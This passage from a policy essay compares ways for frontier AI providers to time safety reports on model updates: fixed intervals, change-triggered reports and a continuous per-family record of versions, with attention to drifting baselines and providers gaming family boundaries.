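This works because the device has a stated purpose, and the changes must stay within it. A frontier model has no such purpose, and a provider often cannot list in advance what its next model will be able to do. The plan would suit smaller updates better, such as new system prompts, adjusted filters and repairs. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, three days after their release, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. A provider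 and a regulator could agree beforehand which tests such a repair must pass and when the provider must undo it. The tests would have to cover the complete update, since changes can cause harm in combination, as they did with GPT-4o.

### Three ways to time the reports

The simplest design is a report at fixed intervals, as in drug safety and in Anthropic's policy. Outsiders know when to expect it, and a provider with bad news cannot skip it by deciding that nothing worth reporting has happened. However, if the provider publishes 30 days after a six-month interval ends, a problem that started at a random point in the interval will be four months old on average. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted less than half that long. Reporting every three months would reduce the average wait to about two and a half months, but staff would write twice as many reports, and some would repeat the previous one. *Risk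 Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) accepts this for quarterly reports on internal models, which it expects to change little if the developer has deployed no new high-risk system.

A provider could instead report only when something important changes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) favours an update whenever a change invalidates the safety case, the developer's published argument that the model is safe enough to use. The paper says developers should also report when they give an internal model a new task with privileged access, even if they think the old safety case covers it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code similarly lets a provider tie lighter tests to dates, computing power, wider user access or new tools.

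The main objection to having important changes trigger reports is that the provider decides which changes are important. Even an honest provider can miss a series of small ones. If each update can raise the rate of some harm by 10% without triggering a report, seven updates will nearly double it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* keeps the quarterly reports as a backstop for this reason. It also calls for a new safety case after a significant unforeseen incident, but this depends on the provider noticing the incident, and harms that build up slowly have no obvious moment that would trigger a report.

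The last design keeps one continuous file for a family of related models, much as a flu vaccine keeps its licence when the strains change. Each version would get an entry on the day of its release, with its dates of service, the changes to its weights, system prompt and safeguards, its test results and, later, its number of users and known incidents. A scheduled report would review the whole file, including retired versions. An urgent incident report could refer to the entry for the version involved, so investigators would not have to reconstruct what had changed. The EU Code gives a reason to record these details immediately, since information about what led to an incident may have been lost or overwritten by the time the provider learns of it.

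Parts of a periodic reporting system for AI models already exist. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports, if it can justify the grouping. OpenAI and Google publish dated release notes, mainly for developers. OpenAI's October entry for "chat-latest" announces a new snapshot without describing how the model's behaviour differs.

A family file that gave only totals could make a bad version hard to notice. Suppose four versions have equal use, and one causes four harms per million users while the others each cause one. The rate for the family is 1.75 per million, which looks like a modest rise, so the file would need separate counts for each version. Providers could also misuse the boundaries between families, by starting a new family to avoid a poor record or by adding a faulty model to a large family with a good record. Product names are not a reliable way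 to set these boundaries, because marketing departments choose them. A better rule would put two versions in the same family only if their answers to a fixed set of logged conversations differed by less than a margin agreed in advance.

The comparison also needs a stable baseline. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends recalibrating monitoring thresholds on a regular schedule and after major system changes. For a product that changes every few weeks, frequent recalibration could build each small rise in harm into the baseline. Monitors could prevent this by comparing each version with both the previous one and the family's first.

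That requires the provider to keep the old versions. Anthropic has committed to preserving model weights for the long term, but it acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models they need for comparative studies. Outsiders would therefore need the provider's help to check a family file. A complete file could also help attackers, so the provider would probably have to publish a shorter version than the one it gave the regulator.
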